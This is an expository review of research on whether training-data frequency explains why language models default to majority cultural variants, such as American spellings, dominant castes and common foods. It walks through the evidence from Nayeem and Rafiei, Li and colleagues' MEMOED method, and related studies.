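# Training-data frequency and majority cultural defaults in language models: the evidence and the rival explanations

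## What the claim says and how a model chooses between variants

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If a user asks one how the eye tells red from green, the answer will need either "color" or "colour", and the question doesn't indicate which. Most models write "color". In *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 questions that contained no distinctively British or American words. Depending on the model, between 66 and 79 per cent of the answers were closer to American than to British English.

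Cultural variants are forms that could fill the same place in a text but belong to different communities. Examples are "color" and "colour", a Hindu and a Muslim wedding in a story set in India, and Thanksgiving and the Dragon Boat Festival in a list of holidays. A model's default is the variant it produces when the prompt does not ask for a particular one. Defaults tend to come from large or powerful communities. The usual explanation, called the frequency explanation here, is that the model produces the variant that occurred more often in its training text. The way developers train models gives a good reason to expect this, though the reason is weaker for a finished chatbot than for a model halfway through its training.

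### From text share to probability

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words split by a program called a tokenizer. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the tokenizer splits "colour" into two tokens, the probability of the word is the probability of the first token multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

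In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model practises this prediction on a very large body of text. After each guess it incurs a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller. Suppose that the text contains many places where either spelling would fit, that "color" fills a share *q* of them, and that the model cannot tell these places apart. If it gives "color" the probability *p* every time, its average penalty is

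−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Take *q* = 0.75, roughly the share of American spellings that Nayeem and Rafiei counted in web text. With natural logarithms, a model that says 75 per cent pays 0.56 on average and one that says 50 per cent pays 0.69. A model that says 95 per cent pays 0.79, so at this stage of training it is worse to exaggerate the commoner spelling than to have no preference at all. The proportion of a variant's occurrences among all occurrences of the competing variants is its text share, and pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards it.

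The same holds for whole distributions. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains that minimising this penalty amounts to minimising the distance between the model's distribution and that of the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a good weather forecaster. When the forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. If scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would still lower the penalty, training has not yet reached a minimum. But the paper's condition concerns averages over many texts, and it points out that a model with no knowledge of language, which spread its probability evenly over all texts, would also meet it. So the argument gives strong reason to expect that the model will give "color" a probability matching its share of the text, but does not guarantee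 this for any given pair of words.

Real text also rarely leaves the choice as open as the formula assumes. A writer who has already used "flavour" will probably use "harbour", and a model that learns this pattern predicts better than one that relies on overall shares. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, tested this on T5, an older Google model that fills gaps in sentences. In sentences that only listed words, T5 gave the British form of the next word 14 per cent of the probability it divided between the two forms when the preceding word had American spelling, and 61 per cent when it had British spelling. The corresponding figures in T5's training text were 9 and 62 per cent.

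This sensitivity develops during training. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) traced four models whose predictions first approached raw word frequencies, then moved away from them as they came to reflect other information. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found the same pattern in more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training. The predictions tracked the frequency of single words first, then of two-word sequences, then of longer ones, and larger models moved further from the raw counts. A word's frequency, its frequency after the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context together accounted for up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words.

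This complicates the frequency explanation, because the share that should predict a default is the variant's share in texts that resemble the prompt, which may differ a good deal from its share in the whole corpus. No prompt is quite neutral, since even a plain question has a language, a level of formality and a likely kind of author. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve et al., 2024) makes the related point that any training corpus represents some variety of language, whether or not anyone chose it.

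Two more steps come between these probabilities and the words a user sees. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then post-train on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. Training on example answers uses the same penalty as pretraining, so it pulls the model towards the frequencies in the examples. Xie and colleagues argue that training on judgements instead moves probability towards whatever earns reward, however rare that was in the data, and that repeated updates can turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots for GPT-4 that fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched it less well after reinforcement learning.

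The last step is decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text. If the model gives "color" a probability of 75 per cent, a program that samples at random will write it three times in four, while a program that always takes the most likely token will write it every time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly random sampling favours the most likely token. A model can therefore produce "color" every time even if it has learned exactly that "color" makes up 75 per cent of uses in its training text.

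### Three meanings of "majority"

People who say that models favour the majority may mean the variant that most people use, the one used in most of the text, or the one with the highest prestige. A variant's population share, the proportion of people in the community that uses it, can differ greatly from its text share. Prestige is harder to measure, but it shows in which variants schools teach and courts use in writing.

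In English spelling, the most frequent variant in training text differs from the one with official standing in many countries, and perhaps from the one most people use. American forms outnumber British ones in all six training corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. British English keeps its standing in education, government and law across South Asia and in Nigeria and Singapore, and European Union institutions also use it. It may even have more users, since India alone has over 1.4 billion inhabitants, several times as many as the United States, though only some of them write in English. A model that writes "color" for a reader in Lagos is therefore following the frequency in its training text rather than the spelling taught in local schools or, perhaps, the spelling used by more people. However, American English has prestige of its own through film, music and software, so the example does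 not fully separate frequency from prestige.

Caste in India separates population share from text share and prestige more sharply. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Hindus dominated the stories, but they are the largest group in the population and very probably in the text too, so that result cannot separate the two explanations. The results for the "General castes", the official term for people outside the groups that the Indian state classes as disadvantaged, are more informative. They make up only about a third of the country, on the figures that the paper cites. When the prompt asked for the participants' caste, their share of the birth stories exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and by 54 in Uttar Pradesh.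 Population share cannot explain that excess. Text share and prestige both could, since high-status groups probably also fill more of the written record. Seth and colleagues could not test text share directly because they lacked good information about the training data, so they compared the stories only with the census.

In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) tested two families of openly available models, OPT and BLOOM, on texts from known locations. Both families represented populations in the United States and Britain well and those in South and Southeast Asia poorly, even though far more people live in South and Southeast Asia. Social, economic and geographic factors did not fully explain the pattern.

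Published explanations often combine more than one of these meanings. *Common to Whom?* (2026) reports that models that have to pick a region to represent India choose Central India 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as expected, and North India 1.14 to 1.32 times. The paper attributes this to Hindi, the language of those regions, having far more web text than languages such as Odia or Kannada, and to Bollywood dominating the country's image at home and abroad. The first reason is about the amount of text and the second is at least partly about prestige, but neither measures how often the practices themselves appear in the training data.

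### Four links, each with its own evidence

The frequency explanation is about text, so its majority variant is the one with the larger text share. It sounds like a single claim but needs four things to be true:

1. The training data contain more of one variant than of its competitor. To show this, someone has to count, in the data that the model really learned from or in something close to them.
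2. The model's output also contains more of one variant when the prompt leaves the choice open. This takes many answers to neutral prompts, because a single answer cannot tell a slight lean from a fixed habit.
3. The two imbalances match variant by variant. Where the text is lopsided the output should be lopsided, and where the text is balanced the output should waver.
4. Changing the data changes the output. Only an intervention can show this directly, that is, an experiment that alters the training data on purpose and compares the resulting models.

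The output imbalance is less settled than most writing on the subject assumes. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, gave models writing prompts that named no country and compared the internal activity behind each response with a profile for each of 22 countries. The closest profile was American for 33.1 per cent of responses and British for 26.9 per cent. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) instead counted how often a model's answer to a subjective question changed when the user added "I am from" and a country. If the answer rarely changes, the default may already suit that country. By this measure, the United States was not the closest culture to any model's default, and it was the most distant for two models, Qwen-32B and Gemma-31B. The two results need not contradict each other, since a story's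 setting and an answer to a question of taste are different outputs. But "models default to America" is too broad a description of the pattern that needs explaining.

The form of the question also matters. In *The Culture Within* (2026), the gap that appeared when prompts gave no cultural information was 21.8 to 26.3 points when three models answered in free text, and −1.4 to 11.2 points when they picked from a list.

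Comparing the imbalances in the training text and the output variant by variant guards against mistaking a common cause for an effect of the text. American companies produce a great deal of web text and also write many of the guidelines by which people judge a model's answers, so the text and the output could both lean American even if the text had no effect on the output. Nayeem and Rafiei found that pairs such as "catalog" and "catalogue" are fairly balanced in the training corpora, unlike "color" and "colour". If frequency influences the choice, models should give similar probabilities to the two spellings in the first pair but not in the second, whereas a general preference for American English would favor the American spelling in both.

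A close match between training data and a model's behaviour is still a correlation. Nielsen and colleagues found such a match, but called some of their conclusions about it tentative because they had used existing models and had not controlled the training data.

### How the claim entered the field

Much of the recent discussion goes back to *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023; published 2024). They asked ChatGPT, in eleven languages, to list ten each of public holidays, songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, historical items and mountains. An item earned a point if, according to Wikipedia, it belonged to a culture that uses the language of the question. Thanksgiving counted only for English, and New Year's Day counted for all eleven languages. Lists in English scored 7.3 out of 10 on average, and lists in the other languages scored 1.4. ChatGPT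 named Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day when asked in Chinese for public holidays.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the predominance of English in the training data, but they did no corpus counts. Their main evidence was a comparison with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu trained on comparable amounts of Chinese and English text. On questions in Chinese, ERNIE scored 7.6 and GPT-4 scored 1.8. The frequency explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but the two models also differ in their makers, their post-training and probably much else.

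Other results in the same study fit less well. An earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 7.0 in Chinese, where ChatGPT scored 1.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that later models received more safety training, most of it in English, so post-training may be a cause along with the data. When they began the question with "In the culture of" and the name of the language, the average score in languages other than English rose from 1.4 to 9.9, so ChatGPT had evidently learned about the local holidays, songs and books.

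Chinese text presumably mentions the Spring Festival far more often than Thanksgiving, so a model that followed frequencies in Chinese text should have produced Chinese holidays. Frequency can explain Thanksgiving only if counts from English text carry over into answers in other languages. This extra assumption may well be true, but it needs its own evidence.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A model's defaults affect what people write with it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States complete writing tasks with and without a model's suggestions. With the suggestions, the Indian participants moved towards Western styles in what they wrote and how they wrote it.

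How to make a model produce minority variants more often depends on why it rarely produces them. If the model never learned the variant, it needs more text that contains it, which is slow and expensive. If it learned the variant but ranks it second, a better prompt or an adjustment inside the model may be enough. Khanuja and colleagues give this distinction as the reason for their work. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is correct there. More Japanese text about pumpkins would not have taught the model anything new, although it might have changed which answer came first.

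If post-training or decoding turns one variant's modest lead into near-total dominance, a community could double its share of the training text and still hardly appear in the output. Seth and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the Indian stories and warn that more diverse training data may not be enough to correct them.

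## Training frequency as the cause: American and British English

American and British English are the most favorable case for testing the frequency explanation, because spellings such as "color" and "colour" mean the same thing and a program can count both. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, a revised version of *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared the two varieties in training text, tokenizers and finished answers, and found an American advantage at every stage. They say that testing whether one stage causes the next would require controlled experiments, such as retraining a model on rebalanced data.

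### Counting American and British words

Nayeem and Rafiei compiled a list of 1,813 word pairs from Wikipedia, the British Council, guides to the IELTS English test and similar sources. About four-fifths of the pairs differ only in spelling, like "organize" and "organise". The rest are different words for the same thing, like "elevator" and "lift". The list includes only single words, so it omits phrases like "parking lot" and "car park".

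For each pair, they counted both forms in six collections of text that developers use for pretraining, and computed

American share = American count / (American count + British count).

They then averaged these shares separately for spelling and vocabulary. The table's last column gives the percentage of whole documents that DiAlign, a broader measure, classed as American.

| Corpus | Kind of text | American share, spelling (%) | American share, vocabulary (%) | Documents classed as American (%) |
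|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | unpublished novels | 87 | 75 | 80 |
| Wikipedia | encyclopedia | 73 | 61 | 72 |
| C4 | web pages | 75 | 67 | 74 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | web pages | 77 | 68 | 74 |
| RedPajama (sample) | mixed | 76 | 66 | 72 |
| Dolma (sample) | mixed | 77 | 68 | 75 |

American spellings are almost certainly more common than British ones in the training data, but the exact share depends on how one counts. Nielsen and colleagues used a different word list from Nayeem and Rafiei's and counted pairs of British or American words that occurred in the same passage. Their results imply that about 80 per cent of such words in C4 and about 66 per cent in Wikipedia are American, compared with Nayeem and Rafiei's 75 and 73 per cent. Some of the words counted as American also come from British writers, many of whom use "-ize". Even in the British National Corpus, a collection of British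 speech and writing, about a quarter of the words that Nielsen and colleagues counted had American spelling. Pairs in "-ize" and "-ise" make up 12 per cent of Nayeem and Rafiei's list, so their audit probably overstates the American share slightly.

The text that developers use after pretraining also contains more American words than British ones. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public post-training datasets and found 28.9 million occurrences of words on their list, 76 per cent of them American. The American share ranged from 65 to 90 per cent across the datasets.

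These counts separate text share from population share better than most cultural comparisons can. More than 80 per cent of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers do not use standard American English (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, *DialectLLM*, 2026). *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts the American share of ChatGPT's users at only 15 per cent. Some other speakers, such as Filipinos, also use American spelling, but probably not enough to make American forms the majority choice. If models still write mostly American English, population share explains this poorly and text share explains it much better. Prestige could also be a cause, since American English has plenty of it online.

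Tokenizers add a further imbalance. Nayeem and Rafiei compared nine, and eight of them needed 3 to 5 per cent more tokens for British spellings than for American ones. All nine needed 13 to 19 per cent more for British vocabulary. This uneven splitting might itself create a preference, and a model can inherit it from another developer. StableLM-2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

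### How DiAlign scores a text

Word counts miss differences such as "at the weekend" and "on the weekend", and a short answer may contain no word from the list at all. DiAlign therefore compares the phrases in a text with those in American and British books. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take every run of two to five consecutive words, called an n-gram. A text of *N* words contains 4*N* − 10 of them, so an answer of 50 words contains 190.
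2. Discard n-grams that include the name of a person, place or organisation, and those made up entirely of words like "in" and "the".
3. Look up how frequent each remaining n-gram is in Google's collections of American and British books, averaged over the years 1950 to 2022. Call the two frequencies *a* and *b*. Discard the n-gram if either is zero.
4. Compute *r* = log₂(*a* / *b*), which is positive if the n-gram is commoner in American books and negative if it is commoner in British ones.
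5. Compute a weight *w* = |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*), which is near 0 when the two frequencies are similar and near 1 when they are far apart. Multiply *w* by 1.5 if the n-gram contains a word from the list of pairs.
6. Add up *r* × *w* for all the American-leaning n-grams to get *A*, and |*r*| × *w* for all the British-leaning ones to get *B*. The American score is *A* / (*A* + *B*), and DiAlign classes the text as American if this exceeds one half.

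Suppose, with invented figures, that "the color of" occurs 12 times per million n-grams in American books and 3 times in British ones. Then *r* = log₂ 4 = 2, and the weight before the bonus is 9/15 = 0.6. "Color" is on the list, so the weight rises to 0.9 and the phrase adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to *A*. If the only other remaining n-gram were "at the weekend", with 1 American and 4 British occurrences per million, it would add 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to *B*. The American score would be 1.8 / 3.0 = 0.6. A phrase that is only 10 per cent more common in American books adds less than 0.01 to *A*, so weak evidence counts for very little.

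Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's US news and half from the BBC's coverage of England, and it classified 93 per cent correctly. However, the passages differ in subject as well as language. Even with names removed, phrases such as "county sheriff" or "borough council" would reveal the country regardless of spelling. DiAlign may do worse on a 50-word explanation of why the sky is blue, because the subject doesn't point to either country.

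### What the models wrote

For the output test, Nayeem and Rafiei took 300 questions that people had typed into Google and 300 from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. They removed any question containing a word from their list, so that the question would not prompt either spelling. Ten models answered each question in about 50 words, once when told to write in "English" and once when told to write in "British English (en-GB)". The table gives the percentage of answers that DiAlign classed as American.

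| Model | Google questions, "English" | Google questions, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 51 | 75 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 42 | 73 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69 | 46 | 68 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74 | 48 | 72 | 39 |
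| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74 | 70 | 73 | 67 |
| Velvet 2B | 73 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Falcon3 7B | 74 | 66 | 66 | 63 |

Each figure is based on 300 answers, so chance could move it by about five points either way, and small differences between models mean little. The American majority under the plain "English" instruction is far too large and consistent to be chance. Models from China, France, Britain, Italy and the United Arab Emirates also wrote about as much American English as those from the United States. This is some evidence against the idea that developers pass on their own national habits, and it fits the idea that the models learned from much the same web text.

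### What the matching totals can show

DiAlign classed 72 to 80 per cent of the documents in six corpora as American, and 66 to 79 per cent of the answers from ten models. The averages were about 75 per cent for the corpora and 73 per cent for the models. These similar figures suggest, but do not establish, that the models reproduce the proportions in their data.

This is hard to accept because Nayeem and Rafiei set the temperature to zero, so the models always output the most likely token. A modest lead for American English in the training data should then have produced almost uniformly American answers.

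The answers may have mixed the two varieties because some subjects elicited British usage. Or they may have been consistently American, and DiAlign misclassified a quarter of them because 50 words on a general subject contain few clues. Counting the American and British spellings would show which, but Nayeem and Rafiei report only the DiAlign results. Either way, it is at least partly a coincidence that 75 and 73 are so close. That does not refute the frequency explanation, which predicts that the majority variant will be the default, but not necessarily that it will appear exactly as often as in the corpus.

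The post-training datasets are also 76 per cent American by word count, so a model that learned its habits entirely from them could produce the same total. Most of the models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the comparison assumes that this data resembles the six public corpora. It probably does, given how alike those six are, but that means the training data hardly varies between models. Ten models with similar data and similar outputs are therefore closer to one observation than to ten. A model trained mainly on British text would be informative if it still wrote American English.

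All ten models used slightly more American English on the Google questions than on the Reddit questions. One might expect the opposite if models follow the text that most resembles the prompt, because Google questions call for encyclopedic answers and Wikipedia is among the least American of the corpora. But the difference averages only two or three points, and Google users probably ask more often about American sport, law and television, which could raise the DiAlign score regardless of spelling. The result is at most weak evidence against the frequency explanation.

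### Probabilities before any text appears

Nayeem and Rafiei also ran a test without DiAlign or decoding. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in one regional form and measured each model's average penalty per token in predicting them. They kept only pairs with equal token counts, to rule out uneven splitting into tokens as a cause. They tested five families of openly available models, each before and after post-training. All ten models had a higher penalty on the British sentence.

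The base models' preference supports the frequency explanation better than the matching totals do, because it appears before any post-training. The penalty doesn't seem to come from models treating "colour" as a mistake. Nayeem and Rafiei measured the similarity between the models' internal representations of the sentences, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The British and American versions had a similarity of 0.989, compared with 0.928 for a sentence with altered letters and its original.

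The gap between the British and American penalties was larger after post-training in all five model families. Post-training may therefore add to a preference that pretraining creates, but the developers used different data and methods, so the comparison cannot identify the cause of the increase. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found that every stage of building a model introduced gaps between English dialects, and that reducing one measured gap did not remove the underlying disparity.

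Nielsen and colleagues knew what text their models were trained on. T5 was trained on C4, and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a collection of web pages that others have since rebuilt. Right after a British word, GPT-2 gave the British form of the next word 64 per cent of the probability it divided between the British and American forms. In the rebuilt corpus, the British form followed 66 per cent of the time. After an American word, the British form got 13 per cent from GPT-2 and appeared 5 per cent of the time in the corpus. The match is close after British words but loose after American ones, where GPT-2 gave the less common British form more probability than its data would suggest.

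They also gave T5 invented words such as "glavour" and "glavor". After a British word, it gave the British-looking form only 44 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for real words. T5 seems to have learned mainly which real words go together, and much less that "-our" goes with "-ise". If so, how well a model handles a British spelling depends heavily on whether that word appeared in its training data, as the frequency explanation predicts.

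### The test that "catalogue" offers

All of these results are averages over many words. Nayeem and Rafiei have the corpus share of every pair and measured prediction penalties for many spelling pairs, but they do not report a word-by-word correlation between the corpora and the models' output. They also do not give separate penalties for the "-og" and "-ogue" pairs, which are fairly balanced and so could test whether models follow frequency or simply prefer American forms.

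The frequency explanation can make quite an exact prediction for each pair. Suppose a base model's probabilities match the text share *q* of the American form, and the rest of the sentence is equally likely after either spelling. The total penalty for the British sentence should then exceed that for the American one by

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

With natural logarithms, this is 1.9 when the American share is 87 per cent, 1.1 when it is 75 per cent, and 0 when the two forms are equally common. A general preference for American forms would instead add roughly the same amount to every British sentence, including those with "catalogue".

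However, the list has only about ten such pairs, and they are balanced because Americans themselves often write "catalogue" and "dialogue". A model that had learned to write like a typical American would therefore use both spellings too. If models do use both, that would be evidence against a blanket preference for whatever the dictionary labels American, which post-training on a house style might produce. It would not show whether the model follows the frequency of each spelling or the habits of its most common kind of author.

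Testing the whole list would be more informative. If the penalty rose steadily with the American share across hundreds of pairs, a blanket preference would be a poor explanation. A penalty that stayed the same whatever the share would count against the frequency explanation. The base models are public, so the test would be easy to run.

### When the user asks for British English

Asking for British English reduced the American share of answers by 24 to 42 percentage points in the seven larger models, but by only 3 to 8 points in StableLM, Velvet and Falcon3. These three small models are more likely to have followed the request badly than to have a stronger American default, because their answers were no more American than the other models' under the plain "English" instruction.

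Their answer lengths give this some support. The answers were supposed to be exactly 50 words long. GPT-4o's averaged 50, while StableLM's averaged 83 on the Google questions and 97 on the Reddit ones, and Velvet's ranged from 8 to 406. But a model that follows one instruction may not follow another. Mistral Small's answers ranged from 13 to 318 words, yet it shifted strongly towards British English, while Falcon3 kept closer to the target length and barely shifted. The small models may also know fewer British forms. Researchers could test this by giving them a passage in British spelling to continue, which doesn't require understanding an instruction.

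Even the larger models' answers were 30 to 51 per cent American after the request. Some of that could be DiAlign's error, but there is no good way to tell how much without British people's answers to the same questions, which nobody collected. If DiAlign also classed a third of those answers as American, the request would have worked almost perfectly.

Users complain that models slip back into American English. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), a contributor reports that in their experience AI cannot keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. Nayeem and Rafiei's figures are weak evidence of such drift. After the request for British English, the average American score was 47 per cent for answers of up to 50 words and 61 per cent for those over 150, but all the answers over 150 words came from StableLM, which had mostly ignored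 the request at any length.

Nielsen and colleagues' results are better evidence that, when a cue is distant, a model can favour the overall majority form more than its training data justify. When ten neutral words separated a British word from the next choice between British and American forms, T5 gave the British form only 52 per cent, although in its training text the British form followed a non-adjacent British word 73 per cent of the time. GPT-2 showed almost the same shortfall. Both models are small and old by current standards, and a large modern model probably keeps track of a distant cue much better.

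### Later models and other Englishes

Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on conversations in nine national varieties of English. Some of the models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, were newer than those Nayeem and Rafiei tested. The models had to name the variety or pick the reply that suited it. The best were right only about 70 per cent of the time, and the models' errors tended to favour the two largest standards, American and British English. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in 33 per cent of cases and called it American in 31 per cent. Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, called it American in 69 per cent.

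Some of the models' mistakes favoured British English. The models tended to mistake Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British, and when Oh and colleagues had models convert American text into Philippine English, the models often put in British spellings that Filipinos do not use. Training frequency could explain this if models default to the common variety that seems nearest, but the prestige of standard American and British English could also explain it. Because the models chose from a list, the results do not show what they would write without one.

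Fleisig and colleagues studied free writing by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They prompted the models with text by native speakers of ten varieties of English, and the models defaulted to standard varieties in their replies. A prompt in Nigerian English should make Nigerian forms more likely, because people who write that way tend to get replies from others who do. Training on example answers in standard English could explain why the models still defaulted to standard forms. Users also may not want models to copy the forms of their dialect. Oh and colleagues consulted native speakers, who judged that models should avoid up to 90 per cent of the grammatical features catalogued for a dialect, even when its speakers use them.

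## Training frequency as the cause: food and clothing in 110 cultures

Most training data is secret, which limited what Nayeem and Rafiei could show. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

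Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, avoided this problem by studying OLMo-7B. Its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, published the model and its training corpus, Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens. Other researchers have indexed Dolma, so anyone can look up how many of its documents mention, say, both Japan and kimonos. OLMo-7B is also a base model, so post-training cannot explain anything it writes. Researchers can therefore compare the training text with the output item by item, although only adding or removing documents would show directly that the text causes the output.

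### How MEMOED labels an answer

Li and colleagues had OLMo-7B continue prompts about food, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, she probably likes to eat", and about clothing, which ended with "is probably wearing". They used 110 cultures, nearly all of them nationalities, and sampled 300 completions for each culture and topic: 100 about a man, 100 about a woman and 100 about a person of unspecified sex. Another model, Llama 3 70B, then picked out 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments from the completions.

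These prompts name a culture, so they test whether the model still gives its most common items when the prompt points to less common ones. This is harder for the model than a strict test of defaults, in which the prompt names no culture.

The next step was to decide which items the model had learned to connect with which culture. Li and colleagues call their method MEMOED, short for "memorization from pretraining document". For each culture and each item that the model produced for it, the procedure is as follows:

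1. Find the training documents that mention both. In each, divide the number of mentions of this culture by the number of mentions of all other cultures, and take the logarithm to base 2.
2. If the result is 0 or more, this culture has at least as many mentions as all the others together. The document then links the culture to the item, provided that the two occur within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest passage OLMo-7B read at once in training. If the result is between −1 and 0, the two must occur within two sentences of each other.
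3. Divide the number of linking documents by the number of all documents that contain the item. This is the contribution score.
4. Compare the scores of all the cultures for which the model produced the item. A culture's z-score is its distance above the average, measured in standard deviations. If it is at least 2.6, the item counts as memorised for that culture.
5. If the model produced the item for five cultures or fewer, skip the z-score and give the label to the culture with the highest contribution score, as long as that score exceeds 1/110.

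An article that mentions India six times and other countries three times scores log₂(6/3) = 1, so it counts as linking India to biryani if the two words occur close enough together. An article that mentions India three times and other countries five times scores log₂(3/5) ≈ −0.74, and counts only if "biryani" occurs within two sentences of "India".

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model produced biryani for 20 cultures. Of the documents that contain the word, 30 per cent link it to India, 6 per cent to Pakistan and 1 per cent to each of the other 18 cultures. The average is 2.7 per cent and the standard deviation is 6.4 points, so India's z-score is 4.3 and Pakistan's is 0.5. Biryani then counts as memorised only for India. In the real data, biryani's highest z-score was 3.86. Roast turkey's was 1.47, so it did not count as memorised for any culture.

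Li and colleagues count by whole document, although OLMo-7B was trained on long documents split into pieces. This probably matters little. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared the two ways of counting how often two terms occur together in OLMo's data, and the counts from the pieces were only about 6 per cent lower.

### How much of the main correlation is built in

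Cultures mentioned in more documents tend to have more memorised items. The rank correlation between the two counts, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorised food, but only 45 had a memorised garment. Li and colleagues conclude that models have trouble memorising items from cultures that the training data rarely mention.

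Li and colleagues give figures for four cultures in the slides for their 2025 conference presentation. The last two columns show the percentages of food answers that were memorised items and generic items (those the model produced for at least half of all cultures).

| Culture | Documents (millions) | Memorised foods | Memorised share of answers (%) | Generic share of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
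| China | 173.2 | 58 | 12 | 80 |
| Mexico | 60.3 | 57 | 43 | 49 |
| New Zealand | 31.4 | 0 | 0 | not given |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 63 |

Corpus counts enter both sides of the correlation between the number of documents that mention a culture and the number of items memorised for it, because an item counts as memorised only if enough documents link it to the culture. The contribution score doesn't correct for this. It divides by the number of documents that contain the item, which is the same for every culture, so the z-score compares raw numbers of linking documents. Nothing in the procedure adjusts for China having 67 times as many documents as Trinidad and Tobago.

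A dish might be linked to Trinidad and Tobago in 1 per cent of the documents about that country, and to China in only 0.05 per cent of the documents about China. Per document, the dish would be 20 times as typical of Trinidad, but it would have about 26,000 links to Trinidad and 87,000 to China. China would therefore have the higher z-score if the model produced the dish for both countries.

Some positive correlation would therefore appear even if the model had learned nothing about culture. A program that picked dishes at random from one list, whatever culture the prompt named, would get more "memorised" labels for China than for Trinidad. Shuffling OLMo-7B's answers among the cultures and recomputing the labels would show how large this effect is, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test. The closer the shuffled correlation came to 0.67, the less of the original correlation would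 reflect learning.

The threshold also works against dishes that several cultures share. If the model produced an item for *n* cultures, and *k* of them have equal numbers of links while the rest have none, each of the *k* has a z-score of

√((*n* − *k*) / *k*).

With a single linked culture this is √(*n* − 1), which reaches 2.6 only when *n* is at least 8. An item that the model produced for six or seven cultures can therefore never count as memorised, although one that it produced for five can. If two cultures share a dish equally, both miss the threshold unless the model produced it for at least 16 cultures. This may partly explain why New Zealand, which shares much of its cooking with Australia and Britain, has no memorised foods despite 31 million documents.

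Li and colleagues ran three checks. In one, they lowered the threshold to 2 and found correlations of 0.69 and 0.57, but they were still comparing the same raw counts.

They also repeated the analysis on a later version of the model, OLMo-7B-0424, with ten cultures, and found correlations of 0.83 for food and 0.59 for clothing. With so few cultures, the clothing correlation could be due to chance. The later version named 107 different foods for Moroccans and 38 for the British, and 97 different garments for Azerbaijanis, 28 for Americans and 26 for the Chinese. At least in these examples, more varied answers do not explain why frequent cultures have more memorised items. A larger share of the items for frequent cultures must pass the corpus test, which is the step that favours those cultures by design.

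The third check gives the labels better support. Li and colleagues asked 257 people born in eight countries whether items were typical of their own culture. They compared the answers with the labels using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, and got 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food. But the check covered only countries with enough participants on the survey platform, including the United States, China, India and Mexico. It left out countries like Trinidad and Tobago, where the bias should be worst.

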